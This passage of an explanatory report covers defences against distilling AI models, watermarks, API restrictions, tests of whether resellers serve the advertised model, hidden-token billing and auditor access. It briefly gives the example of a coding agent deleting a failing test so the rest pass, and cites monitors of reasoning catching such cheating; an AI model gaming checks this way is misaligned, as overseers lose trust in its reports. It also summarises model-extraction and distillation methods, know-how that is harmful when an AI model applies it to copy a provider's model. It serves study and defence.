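The students still made between 56% and 81% of the gain they would have made without the defence. (The gains on GSM8K are smaller in the paper's text than in its table.) The paper gives no scores for the teacher on these tests, but the defence is designed to leave the teacher's expected accuracy for a single account unchanged.

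In a separate test with image models, the defence raised the student's FID, an error measure, from 8.5 to 29.8 when the sharing and grouping were perfect, but only to 9.2 when both were at 70%. A provider would therefore need to group requests very accurately, which is harder with free text than with the fixed image categories in this test.

Diao and colleagues acknowledge that a distiller who worked out the grouping could make the answers more independent again, but they didn't test this. They also simulated the accounts, so nobody has shown how the method performs on a live service. The method could also hinder attempts to estimate token probabilities by dividing the sampling among 3,500 accounts, because each account would receive the same series of answers to the same prompt.

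### A trap made of useless facts

In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) tried to waste a copier's requests with a knowledge honeypot, a set of 1,500 true but unhelpful topics for each subject area, such as obsolete medical theories. Each topic's text mentions three others. When an account appears to be extracting knowledge, the provider adds a sentence mentioning one of these topics to its answers. A program that picks its next question from terms in the last answer may then ask about that topic, then about the three linked to it, and so on.

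The system gives each request a suspicion score based on its length, its use of words such as "define" and "explain", and how long the session has lasted. The formula measures the session's length relative to the attacker's total number of requests, which a real provider would have to guess.

Dai and Dong used GPT-4.1 as the teacher and Llama-3.1-8B as the student. After 500 requests, they measured how often the two models gave the same answer on medical, financial and legal tests. Average agreement was 44.0% without the defence and 37.8% with it. On one medical test, agreement fell from 62.3% to 54.1%. In a log of 200 medical requests sent by the student's program, 90.5% were on useless topics.

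Dai and Dong report no loss of quality for honest users, and none of 8,242 test questions triggered the trap. But those questions were asked separately, and the score rises during a long session. Among simulated heavy users, 95% scored 0.57 or less, just below the threshold of 0.6, so some of the remaining 5% might have crossed it. Any who did would have received true but irrelevant sentences.

The effect shrank from 8.2 points to 1.1 when the copier divided its requests among 20 sessions. With a standard deviation of 1.4 points, that result is hard to distinguish from no effect. The trap also did very little against copiers who work through a fixed list of questions, as many distillers do. Dai and Dong ran the trap themselves in an experiment with a commercial model, and OpenAI did not deploy it.

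*DistillGuard* (2026) says that providers have tried paraphrasing, shortening and deliberately corrupting their output, but without systematic tests of how well these measures work or how much they harm honest users.

### Watermarks that pass into a student

A watermark is meant to prove where copied text came from while leaving the text useful. In one common design, the provider uses a secret key to mark half the vocabulary as favoured at each position, then slightly raises the probability of those tokens. Ordinary text contains about 50% favoured tokens, while watermarked text might contain 55%. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can count the favoured tokens. In 10,000 tokens, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points, so a share of 55% is ten standard errors above chance.

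A student model trained on watermarked text can pick up a weaker preference for the favoured tokens. According to Diao and colleagues, researchers showed in 2024 that a statistical test can detect this preference even when only a small part of the student's training data is watermarked. If 51% of the student's output tokens are favoured, compared with 50% by chance, the difference is only two standard errors in a sample of 10,000 tokens but six in a sample of 90,000. A provider that suspects a competitor of training on its output can collect that much text through the competitor's API.

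Watermarks don't prevent copying, and most of them change the output a little. In Dai and Dong's experiment, a watermark called DRW lowered the student's average agreement with the teacher only from 44.0% to 43.1%, but reduced quality for honest users by 4.8%. The experiment didn't test whether the watermark remained detectable in the student.

If a developer's model showed traces of a provider's watermark, that would be better evidence of copying than the model sometimes calling itself Claude, because the provider chose the watermark and kept its key secret. It still wouldn't show how the developer got the watermarked text, which might have come from web pages or a data vendor. To prove that a laboratory used false accounts, the provider would also need the account records.

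## What restrictions cost developers, customers and auditors

Providers restrict API fields to make extraction harder, but most of these fields exist because ordinary developers had a use for them. The restrictions also make it harder for customers to check that they got the model they paid for, and for outside auditors to find its faults.

### What developers do with the restricted fields

Suppose a company uses a model to sort 10,000 customer messages a day into "refund" and "other". Log-probabilities show how confident the model is in each label. A log-probability of −0.02 means the model gave the label a probability of 98%, and −0.36 means 70%. If 8,000 messages get the first value and 2,000 the second, and the probabilities are accurate, the model mislabels 160 messages in the first group and 600 in the second. Staff who check only the 2,000 uncertain messages can correct 600 of the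 760 errors.

Without log-probabilities, the company could ask the model about each message ten times and send the message to staff if any answers differ. This takes ten times as many requests. It also flags about 1,460 of the confident messages along with 1,940 of the uncertain ones, so staff must check 3,400 messages instead of 2,000.

The probabilities may not be accurate, so the company has to test them on messages with known labels. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that post-training made the model's probabilities a worse guide to whether its answers were correct. Log-probabilities are probably also less useful with reasoning models. The answer token often repeats a conclusion from the hidden reasoning, so its probability can be close to 100% even when the reasoning is wrong. Losing log-probabilities on GPT-6 Astra may therefore hurt developers less than this example suggests.

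People who evaluate models use log-probabilities to see changes that don't show up in test scores. For example, training might raise the probability of a correct answer from 5% to 40% while a wrong answer remains more likely. A model that always gives its most likely answer would then get the question wrong both before and after training.

Logit bias lets a developer adjust how readily a model gives a particular answer. In a yes-or-no classifier that always picks the likelier token, a bias of −1 on "yes" raises the original probability needed for a "yes" from 50% to 73%. Structured outputs can restrict the answer to those two words but can't move the threshold. Without logit bias, a developer who still gets log-probabilities can apply the threshold in their own code. Without either, they have to reword the prompt or sample repeatedly.

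Agents, which work through a task over many model calls, often rely on an editable conversation history. According to Anthropic, the most common edit is a short reminder that a developer's program adds after each batch of tool results and deletes from the next request, so reminders don't pile up. The second most common is cutting or summarising old turns when the conversation grows too long. Programs also rewrite the system message to show the current time, or withdraw a dangerous tool partway through a session. Where Anthropic's preserved thinking checks apply, these edits can now cause an error or make the model lose some of its reasoning.

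Anthropic offers replacements for most of these edits. With the temporary system messages mentioned earlier, a program can leave old reminders in place because they no longer reach the model. Anthropic's server can also summarise old turns. Leaving the history unchanged also keeps it in the cache.

The main burden is rewriting programs. Six of the eight features in Anthropic's guide were still in beta, and a developer whose agent runs on several providers' models may need separate code for each. Developers can also summarise the whole conversation themselves and start again from the summary. Anthropic says this performs about as well as more elaborate methods for most work.

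Visible reasoning helps a developer find out why an agent went wrong. If a coding agent deletes a failing test, its trace may show that it misread an instruction, which clearer wording could fix. Or the trace may show that the agent couldn't find the bug and deleted the test so that the rest would pass, in which case the developer should stop it from editing tests. A summary of the trace might leave out the sentence that distinguishes the two. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a monitor that read a coding agent's reasoning caught cheating much more often than one that saw only its actions. When the provider hides the trace, nobody else can run such a monitor.

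### Checking which model answered

Customers have only the API's responses to tell them which model ran and how many tokens it used. Zhou and colleagues use the term "service integrity" for getting what the contract promises. For every request x, it requires that

D(S(x), M(x)) ≤ ε and c(x) = π(τ(x))

M(x) is the probability distribution of the promised model's output, including any hidden reasoning, and S(x) is the distribution of what the service generates. D measures the distance between them, and ε allows for harmless numerical differences between machines. In the second condition, c(x) is the bill, τ(x) is the number of tokens the service actually used, and π is the published price formula. A customer can't check either condition from a single answer.

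In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested the first condition on companies that host Meta's open Llama models. Meta publishes the models' weights, so the team could compare each host's answers with answers from those weights. In one set of prompts, they asked for continuations of 25 Wikipedia passages and collected ten answers to each. The test uses MMD, the statistic from the traffic detector described earlier, and measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where they have the same character.

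In trials with known changes, such as watermarks or weights stored at lower precision, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. The team then tested 31 endpoints from nine companies in summer 2024, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven differed from Meta's weights. Perplexity's failed every test, and some endpoints were further from the original than a different model would have been. Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose endpoints all passed, and say they told none of the companies about the work before publishing it.

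Outsiders don't have the weights for GPT or Claude, so they have to use the provider's own API as the reference. The test can then show that a reseller differs from the provider or that the provider's model has changed over time, but not that the provider was serving the promised model in the first place.

The output signature that Finlayson and colleagues proposed in 2025 needs the scores at only one position in a reply. A verifier who knows the shape of a model's ellipsoid, described earlier, can undo the stretching that produced it from a sphere. The scores then land on the sphere if they came from that model and almost certainly miss it otherwise. In a test with four open models, the model that had produced the scores was always the closest match, by several orders of magnitude. The method could also distinguish the final version of Olmo 2 from the checkpoint saved just before it.

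The verifier doesn't need the prompt but does need the secret ellipsoid and scores for thousands of tokens. Customers of GPT-6 Astra or Claude get neither. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) raises another objection. The 2025 work showed that the ellipsoid is hard to recover, but not that faking scores that pass the check requires recovering it.

### Resellers that deliver something else

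Customers have more reason to run such tests when they buy through a reseller, either to pay less or because the provider doesn't sell in their country. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 unofficial resellers in the code behind 187 research papers. The researchers tested eight models from each of three resellers by asking questions designed to tell models apart and matching the answers to a database. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed to match the advertised model. The same test wrongly reported a mismatch 3% of the time on endpoints known to serve the advertised model, so such errors would explain only about one of the eleven failures.

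It is less certain which models the resellers used instead. At two services, the answers sold as GPT-5 most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. But they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on the AIME 2025 maths competition. Such a small model is very unlikely to do so well, so the test may have found the nearest match in its database rather than the real source.

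An endpoint can also pass the identity test and still give worse answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three services, but its accuracy on US medical licensing questions was about 37%, compared with 83.8% through Google's API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short.

A basic check of whether a reseller is serving the model it claims now costs less than five cents. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ask a model to choose from a short list, such as numbers or colours, because models differ in which options they pick most often. Suppose the official API returns 7 in 30 of 50 replies and a reseller's returns it in 15 of 50. If both used the same model, a difference this large would occur only about 0.3% of the time. With five such questions and 250 requests, the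 test detected most complete substitutions among 16 models, at an estimated cost of $0.003 to $0.048. It can also flag the correct model if the reseller has changed the system message or sampling settings.

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) audited 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, using questions that the real models usually answer correctly and cheaper models often miss. Seven of the ten low-price services had significantly different accuracy from the official API on at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few services, the difference between the two price groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07). At one low-price service, the model sold as Opus 5 answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% for the official model.

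The results also changed over time. When the team repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, six of the nine flagged services failed again, three passed, and two others failed for the first time. Partial substitution is harder to detect. In simulations where the cheaper GPT-6 Luna answered a quarter of the requests for Astra, the test detected the substitution only 4% of the time, compared with 78% when Luna answered half of them.

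The table shows what each test requires:

| Test | From the API being tested | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 200 to 250 text answers per task | Open weights or a trusted API |
| Finlayson and colleagues | Log-probabilities of thousands of tokens at one position | The model's secret ellipsoid |
| Zhang and colleagues | Text answers | The official API and a database of known models |
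| Miao and colleagues | 250 short text answers | A trusted API, or stored answers from it |
| Wu and colleagues | Text, tool calls, token counts and, where available, the account balance | The official API |

Most of these tests don't need log-probabilities, so removing them doesn't stop customers from checking a reseller. Not having an official account is a bigger obstacle. People who use a reseller because the provider doesn't sell in their country can't easily collect official answers to compare against.

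### Billing for hidden tokens

Customers can't tell whether a bill is correct by comparing answers. Wu and colleagues sent identical requests to the resellers and the official APIs and compared the input token counts. For one request, OpenAI counted 36 tokens, while three resellers reported about 4,400, nearly all marked as cached. The resellers may have added hidden instructions to the request or reported a false count. One of the three let customers query their account balance, which showed that it charged for the extra tokens.

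Customers can detect this kind of discrepancy because they know what they sent and the official API provides a reference count. They have no such reference for hidden reasoning. Zhou and colleagues cite research showing that a model's hidden reasoning is often more than ten times as long as its answer. Suppose a model uses 3,000 tokens of reasoning to write a 300-token answer, at a price of $20 per million output tokens. The correct charge is 6.6 cents. If the provider reported 3,600 reasoning tokens, the charge would be 7.8 cents, and the customer would see the same answer. Across a million such requests, the overcharge would total $12,000.

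A method called CoIn would let an auditor check the number of hidden tokens without reading the whole trace. The provider turns each hidden token into a numerical fingerprint, combines the fingerprints in pairs using a hash function, and repeats the process until one hash remains. It then commits to that hash. The auditor asks about selected tokens, and the provider has to show that their fingerprints lead to the same hash. A second check compares the meaning of the hidden text with the answer, to catch invented reasoning that only inflates the bill. Zhou and colleagues report a detection rate of up to 94.7%.

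CoIn works only if the provider agrees to participate. Of the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, the test by Gao and colleagues was the only check on service integrity that a customer could run alone. Customers can't use it to verify a bill. Zhou and colleagues also compared seven groups of standards and regulations and found that none covered service integrity from the customer's side.

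### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

A provider may also deliberately give some customers less than the model they asked for. Anthropic did this in June 2026 with the safeguard mentioned earlier, which quietly weakened Claude Fable 5's help with some requests about advanced AI development. In *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) gives the example of an AI researcher who would have got a less capable model when using Fable 5 to build their own system. Anthropic disclosed the policy in a 319-page system card. The identity tests above would probably have missed the downgrade, because they mostly use general questions, which the safeguard did not target.

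Some researchers objected to the restriction itself as well as the secrecy. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, proposed that the company with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else could. He argued that the frontier then couldn't advance, but a competitor could use the model to build a better one.

Willison quotes Anthropic as saying that it hid the safeguard because users can probe a visible one, and making it robust enough to withstand that takes time. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard could be narrower, with very few false positives, and that this let it release the model sooner. A filter that nobody knows to evade doesn't have to cover every possible rewording, so it can block fewer innocent requests.

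Within two days of the release, Anthropic promised to make the restriction visible. Flagged requests would openly fall back to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for the refusal. Developers could then exclude the affected answers from their results or use another model. Anthropic kept the restriction, citing its terms of service and national security. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals entirely.

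### Deeper access for auditors

Prompts alone may not show auditors what a model could do in situations nobody has tested. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need access to a model's weights and internal activations, and information about how the company built and tested it. An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt make a failure more likely, instead of guessing. They can also fine-tune the model to find out whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it.

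Auditors don't need to take a copy of the model to run their analyses. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run them on the provider's machines through a special API, or work in a secure facility under a strict contract.

Providers have good reasons to be cautious about giving auditors access. An auditor's account would be more valuable to a thief than an ordinary account, and an auditor might later work for a competitor. But a provider may also refuse access to avoid embarrassing findings, so outsiders can't assume that every refusal is about security.

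The risk depends on how many requests the auditor can make and what each response reveals. In the earlier example, recovering a model's last layer took 26 million requests with logit bias and log-probabilities. A provider could allow a verified auditor 10,000 requests with the top 20 log-probabilities and no logit bias. That would reveal at most 200,000 scores per output position, compared with the 102 million used in the attack. Complete score vectors would be far riskier, because about 2,048 of them are enough to recover that layer. Reasoning traces are also risky in small numbers, since a thousand were enough to improve a student model considerably. Auditors could read the traces on the provider's machines and take away only their findings.

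Customers need less access than auditors. Wu and colleagues suggest signed records covering the requested model, any text added to the input, the tool permissions and the tokens billed. If a provider signed only the answer, a reseller could still pass it on with an inflated bill. Zhang and colleagues suggest that providers offer a simple service for checking a model's identity, along with academic pricing that would give researchers less reason to use resellers.

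Some forms of verified access already exist. In 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify their identity before they could use certain models or see summaries of the models' reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given approved researchers free credits for the ordinary API. Anthropic runs security research programmes that use the stricter identity checks described earlier. Government institutes in the US and UK have tested some models before release under agreements with the companies.

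None of the three large providers appears to have a published access tier in 2026 that gives verified researchers log-probabilities, logit bias or full reasoning traces on models where these are normally unavailable. Researchers who need that access have to negotiate it with the company whose model they want to test.
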